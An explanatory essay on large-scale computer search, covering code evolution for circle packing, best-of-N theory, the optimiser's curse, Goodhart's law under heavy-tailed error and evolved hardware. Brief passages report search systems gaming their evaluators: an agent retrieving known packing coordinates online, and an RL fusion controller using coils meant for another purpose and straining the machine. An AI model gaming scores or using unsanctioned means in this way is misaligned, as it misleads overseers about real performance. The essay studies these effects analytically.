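# Novel methods found by large-scale computer search, and why they can be hard to understand and to reuse

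## What large-scale search is, and what counts as novel, uninterpretable and narrow

In large-scale computer search, a computer proposes many possible solutions to a problem, scores each one automatically, and uses the scores to decide what to propose next. Engineers have used it to design circuits and antennas, mathematicians to find constructions and proofs, and machine-learning researchers to find training methods. The approach needs little theory about the problem, but it does need a quick and reliable way to tell a better solution from a worse one, and enough computing time to apply that test thousands or millions of times.

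Some results of large-scale computer search have surprised specialists. By reputation, they come only from enormous computing effort, nobody understands them, and they are useless outside the problem that produced them. Whether they deserve this reputation depends partly on what "large-scale", "uninterpretable" and "narrow" mean.

A *candidate* is one proposed solution, such as a program, a circuit, a proof or a training rule. The *search space* is all the candidates a search can propose. The *evaluator* is the automatic procedure that gives each candidate a score or a pass/fail result. The *search budget* is how much the search may use, measured in candidates, evaluations, computing time or money.

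### The loop, with 26 circles

In one circle-packing problem, the goal is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may touch but not overlap, and none may extend outside the square. An answer consists of two coordinates and a radius for each circle, or 78 numbers in all. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) states the constraints as inequalities. Every circle i, with center (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, must satisfy rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, and every pair of circles i and j must satisfy (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)².

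An evaluator for this takes a few lines of code to check the 325 pairs and then the 26 circles. Finding good numbers is much harder because the problem has many local optima, which are arrangements that no small adjustment can improve, even though a quite different arrangement is better.

In *code evolution*, a language model proposes programs that output the 78 numbers. People supply a problem statement, an evaluator and a crude starting program. A common starting program, reprinted in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), puts one circle in the center, eight in a ring around it and sixteen in an outer ring, then shrinks the radii until nothing overlaps.

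Xing, He and colleagues (2026) write the loop as a seven-line algorithm in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*. The algorithm builds a prompt from the task and from earlier programs with their scores. It then has the model write a new program, runs that program, and scores the output. It repeats these steps until the budget runs out, then returns the best program.

They ran this ten times on the 26 circles, with one small model and 512 model calls per run. Each call gave the model the best program so far, which was replaced only by a program with a strictly higher score. A score of 1 means a sum of radii of 2.635, the result of AlphaEvolve, a code-evolution system from Google DeepMind. In one run, the model wrote programs that laid the circles out by hand until the thirteenth generation, when a program passed its layout to an optimiser from SciPy, a standard Python library. The optimiser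 adjusted centres and radii together. The score jumped from 0.56 to 0.84 and reached 0.998 by generation 24. Another run produced hand-made layouts for 437 generations, the last 110 of them stuck at 0.82, and jumped to 0.98 when a program used the optimiser. Hand-made rows of equal circles reach at most about 0.89 because they waste space in the corners and at the row ends.

### Kinds of search, and what each can search over

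In random sampling, the model gets no feedback on earlier programs. It gets the same prompt every time, and the experimenter keeps the best result. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, drew 2,000 programs per problem this way. Random sampling works on any space that can be sampled, and all the samples can be drawn at once. Xing and colleagues treat sampling and refinement as the two extremes of dividing a budget of C model calls into T rounds of N programs each, so that C = T × N. When T = 1, all the programs are independent samples, and when T = C, they form a single chain of revisions.

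Evolutionary search repeatedly makes new candidates by altering or combining earlier ones, favouring those that scored well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's two parts as a generator, which varies the candidates, and an evaluator, which selects among them. Many systems keep several separate populations, or islands, so that variants of one early success do not replace all the other candidates. The method can handle anything a computer can copy with changes, such as lists of numbers, wiring diagrams or program text.

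Tree search suits candidates that are built in steps. Each partial candidate is a node, each possible next step is a branch, and the scores further down a branch determine how much effort it gets. For the circles, each step could place one circle, or it could be a choice about how to state the problem mathematically before solving it. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes Autoformulation, a system that searches over such formulations for optimisation problems in general.

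Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the proposer. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) applies it to circle packing by training the language model during the search, so the scores of earlier programs affect how the model writes later ones. The search then covers the model's parameters as well as the programs. This requires only a score for each candidate; nobody has to calculate how a small change to the candidate would affect its score.

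Gradient training does require that. For every number in the candidate, it computes which direction of change improves the score, then moves all the numbers a little way in that direction. This is very efficient for continuous quantities, such as circle centres or the weights of a neural network, but it doesn't work on program text, which can't change by tiny amounts. One kind of search can also run inside another. SciPy's optimiser follows slopes inside a program that a language model proposed. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) prints a gradient-training program for finding ways to multiply matrices, which evolutionary search had heavily rewritten.

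Every kind of search requires someone to choose the space. Novikov and colleagues list several options for a single problem: evolve the raw answer, a function that constructs it, or a program that searches for it. The choice limits how good the result can be. When Gideoni and colleagues restricted the circles to a radius of at most 0.1, every method they tried stopped at a sum of 2.514. Good unrestricted packings contain circles with a radius of about 0.13, which more searching in the restricted space could not have produced.

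### Two things that "scale" can mean

"Large-scale" can refer to the number of candidates tried. For the 26-circle problem, Xing and colleagues report counts from about 150 model calls in ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system, to 204,800 programs in a single run of ThetaEvolve. Each program may run an optimiser that tries many arrangements, so the total depends on whether one counts programs or arrangements. Published figures also tend to describe the best run without stating how many runs there were. Peran and colleagues note that FunSearch, a predecessor of AlphaEvolve, reached its best-known mathematical result in 4 of 140 runs. A fair count for that result would include all 140 runs.

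The other meaning is the variety of the data on which the evaluator scores each candidate. In the circle problem, the data don't vary because there is only one square and one number of circles. Variety matters when the candidate is a rule that people intend to reuse. In *meta-learning*, for example, the candidate is a learning rule, and the evaluator scores it by training a system with it. Scoring well on three training tasks is a very different test of the rule from scoring well on three thousand.

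Testing more candidates can make the result worse when data are limited. Each extra candidate scored on the same small set of problems is another chance of *overfitting*, which means scoring higher because of accidental features of those problems that do not recur elsewhere. More varied data reduces that chance. "It took scale to find this" could therefore mean that the search needed many candidates or that it needed more varied data, and these claims require different experiments.

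### Grades of novelty

A solution can be new to the searcher, absent from the published record, or unlikely to have been reached by people at all.

A result is new to the searcher if nothing that went into the search contained it. Showing this means checking the model's training data, the prompt, the starting program and anything retrieved from the web. Gideoni and colleagues point out that their language models had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, several months before AlphaEvolve's packing came out, so the models cannot have memorised it. A prompt can also contain a fair part of the answer. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for this problem states the best known sum, advises circles of different sizes and recommends SciPy's optimisers. Web access makes it hard to list every input. *EvoDuet* (2026) reproduces queries in which an automated agent looks online for "explicit numerical center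 and radius coordinates" of a packing with a sum near 2.6359, so that the next program can start from a known solution. A high score from such a run may be useful, but it isn't evidence that the search discovered the packing.

Showing that a solution is absent from the published record requires searching that record. This is unusually easy for circle packing because Packomania, a public table of best known packings, lists the highest known sum of radii for each number of circles. For 26 circles, the value was 2.635983084919 in October 2026. A valid packing with a higher sum cannot have been in the table, though it may not differ in any interesting way. The best known sum was 2.634 before AlphaEvolve, then 2.63586, then 2.63597 in *The FM Agent* (2025), and the current entry is higher by about one part in 300,000. A gain that small could come from a new arrangement or from fine adjustments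 to an old one, and telling them apart requires comparing which circles touch. Most fields have no such table. In those fields, "absent from the record" means that somebody looked and found nothing, and the idea may still be in an old thesis under another name.

The claim that people would never have found a result on their own rests on circumstantial evidence about how many specialists tried, for how long, and with what tools. A single independent derivation by a person would refute it, but it is hard to think of an observation that would establish it. The evidence looks weak for the packing of 26 circles, because general-purpose solvers now also produce very competitive results when given a plain mathematical statement of a packing problem. People also contribute to the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months finding the hidden constraints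 and scoring rules that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions, and it is not obvious how to divide the credit. Peran and colleagues report a continuing debate over even the weaker question of how far language-model search can find genuinely new algorithmic ideas, as opposed to recombining patterns from its training data.

### Grades of interpretability

Reading a solution means following what it consists of and what it does. Checking it means confirming, by hand or with a trusted program, that it meets its specification. Explaining it means giving reasons why it works that are good enough to predict what would happen if some part of it changed. A solution is *uninterpretable* when no person can yet explain it, even if there is no doubt that it is correct.

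The circle packings are an example of results that are easy to check but hard to explain. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) prints a 26-circle program written by a language model, with a summary of its steps: start from a rounded hexagon, disturb it at random, use simulated annealing (which sometimes accepts a worse step to escape a local optimum), then optimise centres and radii together. Anyone who reads Python can follow the program, and the evaluator can check its output in a moment. Packomania lists 78 contacts for its record packing, with 16 circles against the boundary, 10 inside and no symmetry. Since there are also 78 unknown numbers, the pattern of contacts is probably enough to fix every centre and radius. But the program doesn't explain why that pattern beats its rivals, because it works by trying arrangements and keeping the best. The check shows that a packing is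 valid, but not whether a better one exists.

Not every found solution is like this. Xing and colleagues also asked their model to place 16 points so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair, a related problem. Some runs settled on about fifteen lines of code that put five points evenly on a circle of radius r and eleven on a circle of radius R = r(1 + 2 sin(π/5)). The formula makes sense because neighbours on the inner circle are 2r sin(π/5) apart and the gap between the circles is exactly the same, so neither gap is larger than necessary. This answer scores 0.96 of the best known value, so a better but less tidy one exists.

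A result can be easy to verify without being easy to understand. A bare list of 78 coordinates, for example, can be checked easily but gives a reader almost no insight. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, present readability as the advantage of searching over short programs, and quote the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who found the results "far conceptually richer than a mere list of numbers". Readable code can still mislead. The matrix program that Novikov and colleagues print has a step labelled "hallucination loss", which replaces some values with random noise. A comment in the code gives the step's purpose as encouraging exploration, but finding out whether it does so requires an *ablation*, which means removing the step and measuring what changes.

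### Narrow solutions and failed transfer

A *narrow* solution applies to one problem or a small family of problems, however well it works there. The coordinates of 26 packed circles are about as narrow as a solution can be. They don't help with packing 27 circles, and nobody claimed they would. The 27-circle problem has its own row in Packomania, and its record packing has a mirror symmetry that the 26-circle record lacks.

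*Transfer* fails when a method is expected to keep its advantage on other problems, data, models or hardware, and does not. Detecting this takes a *held-out test*, a measurement on problems or data that the search never used for scoring. Gideoni and colleagues ran such a test on agentic scaffolds, which are programs that combine several model calls to answer one question. They used search methods to design scaffolds on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, then tested the best ones on the 2025 questions. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, against about 5% for a hand-made scaffold that takes a majority vote among several answers. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would account for some of the fall. The searches had also partly selected scaffolds for lucky scores, because re-running the winners ten times on the 2024 questions gave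 lower accuracies than the searches had recorded.

Transfer can also fail within a single problem. On circle packing, two simpler search methods did worse with ShinkaEvolve's expert hints than with a prompt that had almost no hints.

How narrow a find is depends on whether one means the result, the program that produced it or the search technique. The coordinates of a circle packing serve one case. The program behind them might work for other numbers of circles after a small edit, and code evolution as a technique applies more widely still. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* reports ten new records for packings of between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $28. A narrow rule can also be exactly what its users want. Fawzi and Romera Paredes describe a FunSearch program for packing items into bins that fitted the particular data and used fewer bins than the established rules of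 thumb.

### The claims at issue

The usual account of large-scale search combines four claims that could be true or false separately. Its supporters say that search finds solutions which specialists had not found and perhaps never would have. They say these finds depend on scale, so a search with far fewer candidates or far less varied data would have missed them. They also say the finds are uninterpretable because of how search works, not merely because nobody has studied them yet, and that they are narrow or fail to transfer when people try to reuse them. Critics point to found methods that are short, readable and general, and attribute much of the rest of the account to weak comparisons and unfinished analysis. Researchers can examine the claim about scale by varying the search budget or the data, the claim about interpretability by dissecting and ablating the found methods, and the claim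 about reuse by running held-out tests.

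## Theory of choosing the best of many candidates

When a search draws candidates at random and keeps the best, one can calculate how much a larger search would improve the result. The improvement depends on how widely the candidates vary in quality, how accurately the evaluator measures that quality, and whether later candidates build on earlier ones. Theory is also relevant to what the best candidate will look like, and in particular to whether a search that selects only for performance tends to return candidates that nobody can explain.

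### How the best score grows with N

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the evaluator makes no mistakes. Far above the mean, the share of candidates better than a level x falls roughly as exp(−x²/2σ²). The best of N candidates should lie near the level that about one candidate in N exceeds. Setting exp(−x²/2σ²) equal to 1/N gives x ≈ σ√(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm.

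A short proof, which *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) prints in full, shows that this value is a ceiling. Take any positive number δ. The exponential of δ times the best quality cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of δ times every candidate's quality. Taking averages and then logarithms gives

E[best] ≤ (ln N)/δ + σ²δ/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when δ = √(2 ln N)/σ, and there it equals σ√(2 ln N).

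The square-root formula noticeably overestimates the true average. For 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000 candidates, it gives 2.15σ, 3.72σ and 5.26σ, while the true averages are 1.54σ, 3.24σ and 4.86σ. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge people to stop using the formula as an estimate unless N is "fantastically large". Subtracting one more term removes most of the error. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) gives this term as (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln N), with γ ≈ 0.577. For 1,000 candidates, it lowers the estimate from 3.72σ to 3.27σ.

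So the returns diminish quickly. Going from a thousand candidates to a million takes 1,000 times as much computation and multiplies the gain by 1.5. New best candidates also become rarer as the search goes on. The Nth draw has a 1 in N chance of beating all the earlier ones, so a million draws produce on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000 records, or about 14.

These results assume that quality is normally distributed. If quality has a hard upper limit, as the sum of radii in a circle packing does, the gains eventually stop. If quality has a very heavy upper tail, more sampling helps far more. For the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has enormous outliers, DasGupta and colleagues put the median best of N draws at about N/(π ln 2), so doubling the number of draws roughly doubles the median best. Whether a result needed a large-scale search therefore depends partly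 on the shape of the upper tail, which people rarely know before they search.

### When later candidates build on earlier ones

The proof above does not require the candidates to be independent. If they all come from the same normal distribution, the expected value of the best is at most σ√(2 ln N), however they are correlated. Correlation usually lowers this expected value, because similar candidates partly repeat one another. If every pair has correlation ρ, the expected best is √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent candidates. With ρ = 0.75, a million candidates do about as well as 80 independent ones.

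In *Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues (2026) sampled only two programs per round because their language models often wrote conceptually identical ones, even at a setting meant to produce variety.

Building on earlier candidates avoids the limit on independent sampling because each round raises the average quality of the next. Suppose each round makes ten variants of the current best candidate, and their quality varies around that candidate's with standard deviation s. Keeping the best of the ten gains 1.54s per round, or 154s over 100 rounds. Drawing the same 1,000 candidates independently from the original distribution gains 3.24σ, where σ is that distribution's standard deviation. Building in rounds gains more if s is more than about 2% of σ, and its gain grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

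That calculation assumes that variants of a good candidate are, on average, as good as their parent. But most changes to a well-tuned program make it worse. A chain can also get stuck at a local optimum until a larger change succeeds, as happened in the circle-packing run that stalled at 0.82.

A chain also makes the outcome depend more on early luck. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) searched for algorithms that solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of three-part conditions. They based each new design on one or more earlier ones, and measured the largest problem size at which an algorithm solved more than half of 100 test cases within a fixed budget. Two runs used the same scoring rule, started from an algorithm that reached 453 variables, and produced 166 new designs each. One reached 2,560 variables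 and the other 640. Independent draws would normally leave less to luck. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the best of 166 draws a standard deviation about 0.4 times that of a single draw. Two runs are too few to measure the spread properly, but the gap between them makes it look unsafe to compare two search methods using one run of each.

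### Evaluator error and the optimiser's curse

Evaluators make errors, and choosing the highest score favours candidates whose errors happened to be positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect for decisions in general. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average.

If all the options are equally good and only the errors differ, the winner's score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options, and by about two with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Real differences between the options reduce this overstatement, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. A simulation error had made their published figures too low. When the three true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007)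 gives an overstatement of 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22. When they are spaced three standard deviations apart, the overstatement is 0.07.

Suppose a candidate's score in a search is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, and both are independent normal variables with mean zero and the same variance. V and X are then interchangeable, so among all candidates with a score of u, each averages u/2. The same holds for the winner if the search selects only by score. If the variances differ, true quality makes up, on average, a fraction var(V)/(var(V) + var(X)) of the score.

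The table gives the results in standard deviations of true quality. The scores have a standard deviation of √2 in these units, so the winning score is √2 times what it would be with a perfect evaluator.

| Candidates | True quality of winner, perfect evaluator | Score of winner, noisy evaluator | True quality of winner, noisy evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
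| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.87 | 3.44 |

A larger search finds a better candidate, but the winner's score also overstates its quality by more. Even so, the winner among a million candidates here is truly 3.44 standard deviations above average in quality. Because the scores are noisy, it takes about a quarter of a million candidates to match what a perfect evaluator finds among 1,000. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out that, unless score and quality are perfectly correlated, the top scorer becomes less likely to be the best candidate as N grows.

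Using part of the budget to repeat measurements can help. With 1,000 evaluations, scoring 500 candidates twice and averaging gives a winner with a true quality of about 2.48, against 2.29 for scoring 1,000 candidates once. A fresh score for the winner alone, like those from Gideoni and colleagues' re-runs, also removes the exaggeration, because the new error is not biased upward.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior estimate of how good candidates tend to be, which pulls high scores down. This changes the expectations but not the choice, unless some scores are noisier than others, in which case the choice can change too. One commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls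 of a 20-sided die, and the highest reads 60. Someone who trusts the labels would choose that box and get five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds.

Other commenters there ask where the prior should come from. This is a fair objection for a new kind of candidate, but it is weaker where many similar tests provide a track record. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) report that their version reduced bias more than existing methods in real-world evaluations at Meta, even when its modelling assumptions failed badly.

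Repeating a test does not reduce an error that is the same every time. If a benchmark always overrates some type of program, only a different test will expose the mistake. An exact checker, such as the one for circle packings, has no random error, but it can still contain a loophole.

### Goodhart's law and heavy-tailed error

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The equal-variance example is a mild case, in which the score is inflated but a higher score still tends to indicate a better candidate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the outcome can be much worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

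They consider all candidates whose score U = V + X is at least some threshold t, where V is true quality and X is error, and ask what happens to the average of V as t rises. They assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. X must satisfy a slightly stronger condition than heavy tails: when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is huge. The upper tail of V must also be thinner than that of X by a sufficient margin. Under these conditions, the average of V among the selected candidates tends to its average among all candidates, so extreme selection ends up no better than picking at random. This happens because a very high score is much more likely to come from a single enormous error than from high quality or a combination of the two. When error accounts for nearly the whole score, the score provides almost no information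 about V.

By contrast, if errors are sufficiently thin-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected candidates grows without bound. Errors are sufficiently thin-tailed if, as t increases, the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t, as it does for normal errors.

These results describe a limit, so Kwa and colleagues also simulated searches of realistic size. They drew up to 65,536 candidates, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this 100 times for each setting. In most settings, quality had twice the standard deviation of the error, which should favour the search. With normal errors, the selected candidate's true quality kept rising as the number of candidates grew. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors (both heavy-tailed), it rose at first and began to fall between 100 and 1,000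 candidates. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance, selection never brought a significant gain. A larger search can therefore return a worse candidate, even though the best score keeps rising.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the best score of n samples grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ) if the distribution's tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ. It concludes that picking the best of n avoids the severe collapse that Kwa and colleagues proved possible for another kind of training. The bound limits how inflated a score can become, but a modest score may still be mostly error. The bound also doesn't cover lognormal or Student-t errors, whose tails are too heavy.

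Researchers don't yet know how common heavy-tailed evaluator errors are. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models, which are neural networks that score text, and found scores consistent with thin tails. But they show that even with thin tails, the highest scores can go to mediocre candidates if errors depend on quality. In their counterexample, V is normal with variance 1. The evaluator is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from the average and adds a normal error with variance 4 for the rest. The errors are unbiased and thin-tailed, yet the highest scores go to candidates within one standard deviation of the average.

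Another possible defence is to change the evaluator during the search. Zhang and colleagues had language models write 42 scoring rules and ranked designs by a vote that gave more weight to rules that agreed with the others. In a direct comparison, this method reached 1,280 variables, while two runs with a fixed expert rule reached 2,560 and 640. Two poorly chosen fixed rules produced no improvement over the starting algorithm. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a majority of similar rules can be wrong together.

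### The counting argument for opacity

Noise affects how good a winner is. Whether anyone can understand it is a separate matter, and the main theoretical reason for pessimism comes from counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ strings that are more than k bits shorter. Whatever fixed scheme one uses to decode short strings into long ones, fewer than one n-bit string in 2ᵏ has a description more than k bits shorter than itself. At k = 20, that is less than one in a million. (The length of the shortest description is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity.)

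Suppose a search draws a million candidates uniformly from all programs of some length. The chance that any of them has a description more than 40 bits shorter than the program itself is below one in a million. Scoring only chooses among the candidates drawn, so the winner will almost certainly be nearly incompressible. If explaining a program means giving a much shorter account of it, then nearly every program of that length has no explanation, and nothing in this kind of search favors the few that do.

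The arithmetic is correct, but its implications for understanding are less clear because it concerns the program's text, not what the program does. A 1,000-bit program might have 50 bits that affect its behavior and 950 that could be anything. As a string it is incompressible, but someone who found the 50 bits could ignore the rest.

Filler of this kind also makes simple behaviour more likely. A behaviour that needs 50 particular bits occurs in 2⁹⁵⁰ of the 1,000-bit programs, and one that needs 900 occurs in only 2¹⁰⁰. So uniform sampling of programs heavily favours simple behaviours. In 2018, Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis proposed a general form of this simplicity bias for maps from inputs to outputs, in which the probability that a random input produces output x is at most 2^(−aK(x)−b). Here K(x) is an estimate of the complexity of x, and a and b are constants for the particular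 map. They found the pattern in several different systems, including the folding of RNA sequences into shapes. For this bias to appear, the map itself has to be simple, and many inputs have to share each output. The formula gives only an upper bound, so a simple output can still be rare. Simple behaviours come up often whether or not they score well, so the bias helps only if some simple behaviour is good enough to win.

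Evolutionary search also samples unevenly, but its bias can favor complex solutions. In genetic programming, which evolves program code, programs tend to grow longer without getting better, a problem known as bloat. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli argued in 1997 that selection for performance causes bloat because, as in the counting argument, many more long programs than short ones achieve a given score. Many practitioners therefore penalize length.

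When a language model writes the candidates, the assumption that they are drawn uniformly fails. The model learned from code that people wrote to be read, so it will propose familiar structures and named steps far more often than arbitrary strings. That should make the programs it finds more readable, but not necessarily short. Seleznyov and colleagues searched for programs that use a language model's internal signals to estimate whether a factual claim is false. They asked for at most three features in the prompt. gpt-oss-120b stayed within that limit, while Claude models routinely used between 10 and 30. The best Claude program was a weighted sum of 36 features, none of them dominant.

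The search scored programs on one dataset, and Seleznyov and colleagues tested the results on that dataset's test set and on eight others. The larger programs did better on average, whereas one would expect them to do worse if the extra features were mostly overfitting. Seleznyov and colleagues conjecture that the model's prior knowledge kept the programs from fitting chance patterns in the data. The comparison can't establish this, because the models differed in many ways besides the number of features they used. It does show that, despite an explicit request for simplicity, a search can produce complex programs that perform better than simpler ones. It is debatable whether a sum of 36 terms is opaque, since anyone can read each term but there is no short explanation of the whole.

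### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that a method which does well on one kind of problem must do badly elsewhere. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search in 1997. Take a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every function f that assigns a score to each candidate. A search algorithm a picks candidates one at a time, may use all the scores it has seen so far, and never tests a candidate twice. Let d be any sequence of m scores. Then, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

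Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂).

Averaged over all functions with equal weight, the probability of getting any given sequence of scores is the same for every algorithm. All algorithms, including blind guessing, therefore perform equally well on average by any measure that depends only on the scores.

With three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions from candidates to scores. One algorithm tests A and then B. Another tests A, then tests B if A scored 1 or C if A scored 0. For both algorithms, each of the four possible pairs of scores occurs for exactly two of the eight functions, so using A's score to choose the next candidate gives no advantage on average across all eight.

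This theorem is hard to apply to methods found by search because it gives all functions equal weight. By the counting argument, almost all of these functions are patternless tables, in which the score of one candidate gives no information about any other. Real problems have patterns that optimisers rely on. For example, moving one circle slightly changes a packing's score only slightly. Later work showed that, with equal weights, the theorem holds for a set of functions exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set. The set of problems people want to solve does not meet this condition, because it does not include circle packing with randomly shuffled scores.

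A method can therefore outperform its rivals on every problem of practical interest, as long as it does worse on patternless tables that nobody needs to search. The theorem applies equally to methods found by computer and methods designed by people, so it doesn't show that found learning rules must be narrower than textbook optimisation algorithms. It does establish that any advantage comes from a match between the method and the structure of the problems. A rule found on one family of problems will transfer to others to the extent that they share the structure it uses, which can only be determined by testing.

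### Wolfram's claim about irreducible computation

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer behind Mathematica, makes a stronger claim than the counting argument. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no method gets its result with substantially less work than running it step by step. In a 2024 essay on minimal models of machine learning, he argued that training works by finding pieces of irreducible computation that happen to perform the task. If he is right, there is generally no neat explanation of how a trained model works, however hard researchers look for one.

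His evidence comes from systems much simpler than neural networks. He used grids of cells in which each cell's state follows from its neighbours' states by one of a few fixed rules. He trained them by changing the rule at a random place and keeping the change if the result got no worse. The grids learned to compute the functions he set, but different runs produced different arrangements of rules, with no mechanism that he could recognise. The experiments show that random changes and selection are enough to produce working systems that look unintelligible, without gradients or large networks.

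They are weaker evidence that no explanation exists. A mechanism may exist even if no one can see it in a picture of a grid, and it is hard to prove that there is none. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent formal system of mathematics has a fixed limit on how complex it can prove a particular string to be. Beyond that limit, it can't prove that any particular string lacks a shorter description, although nearly all strings lack one. Irreducibility is hard to prove too. One of Wolfram's standard examples is Rule 30, a one-line rule that produces a seemingly random pattern. In 2019 he offered prizes for results on open problems about it, including whether there is a shortcut to computing its central column.

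Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld raised a different objection in 2004. They grouped the cells of simple automata into blocks and looked for rules that described the blocks alone. Even for some automata that are irreducible cell by cell, meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting their detailed behaviour, they found simple block-level rules whose behaviour could be predicted. Wolfram holds that irreducible systems always contain pockets of reducibility, so the disagreement is partly about whether those pockets cover what people want to know.

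A method's result can also be hard to predict even when it is easy to explain why the method works. Nobody can give the final coordinates of a circle packing without running the optimiser or doing equivalent work, but the optimiser improves the packing because it keeps moving the circles in directions that raise the score. A method found by search could be irreducible in its details and still have a similarly simple explanation.

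## Case reports of evolved circuits, antennas and physics experiments

The best-known strange designs found by computer search are pieces of hardware. In each case, someone ran a search that produced a design that looked wrong to specialists, then measured it, simulated it or tried to work out why it performed well. The details matter because popular retellings tend to leave out the parts that people later explained.

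### Thompson's tone circuit

In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used evolutionary search to design a circuit that tells a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He ran the search on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) reports that he used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 array of cells. Each candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits that set what each cell computed and which neighbours it took input from.

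The output was supposed to be 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought it couldn't be done. A cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than the delay of any of its parts.

The search started with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Each new generation kept the best string unchanged and added 49 recombined and mutated copies of the better strings, with an average of 2.7 mutations each. Running 5,000 generations required about 250,000 evaluations, which took two to three weeks at five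 seconds each.

Thompson had to design the scoring carefully. His earlier experiments had failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, so small improvements did not raise the score. He also had to adjust the score so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output got zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits. Even with these adjustments, the best circuit was still mostly copying its input after 220 generations. The best circuit's output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

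To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked. He could not fix the outputs of 32 of the 100 cells without harming the circuit, yet several of those 32 had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these severely degraded performance. Thompson suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

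A designer would have excluded such effects from the start. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that behaves like a clean switch only under certain conditions. Designers keep to those conditions, split a circuit into modules and restrict how the modules interact, because otherwise they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Thompson's evaluator measured voltage on a physical chip, so any effect that improved the voltage raised the score, whether or not it was part of the official model of the chip. A search using a simulator of ideal logic gates could not have found this circuit, because an unconnected cell has no effect in the simulator.

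Other searches have exploited effects or equipment in the same way. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that when they tried to evolve an oscillator, some circuits instead worked as radios and picked up a signal from nearby computers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from fusion research in which a controller trained by reinforcement learning kept a plasma stable with coils meant for another purpose. This strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team removed those coils from the controller's options and trained it successfully.

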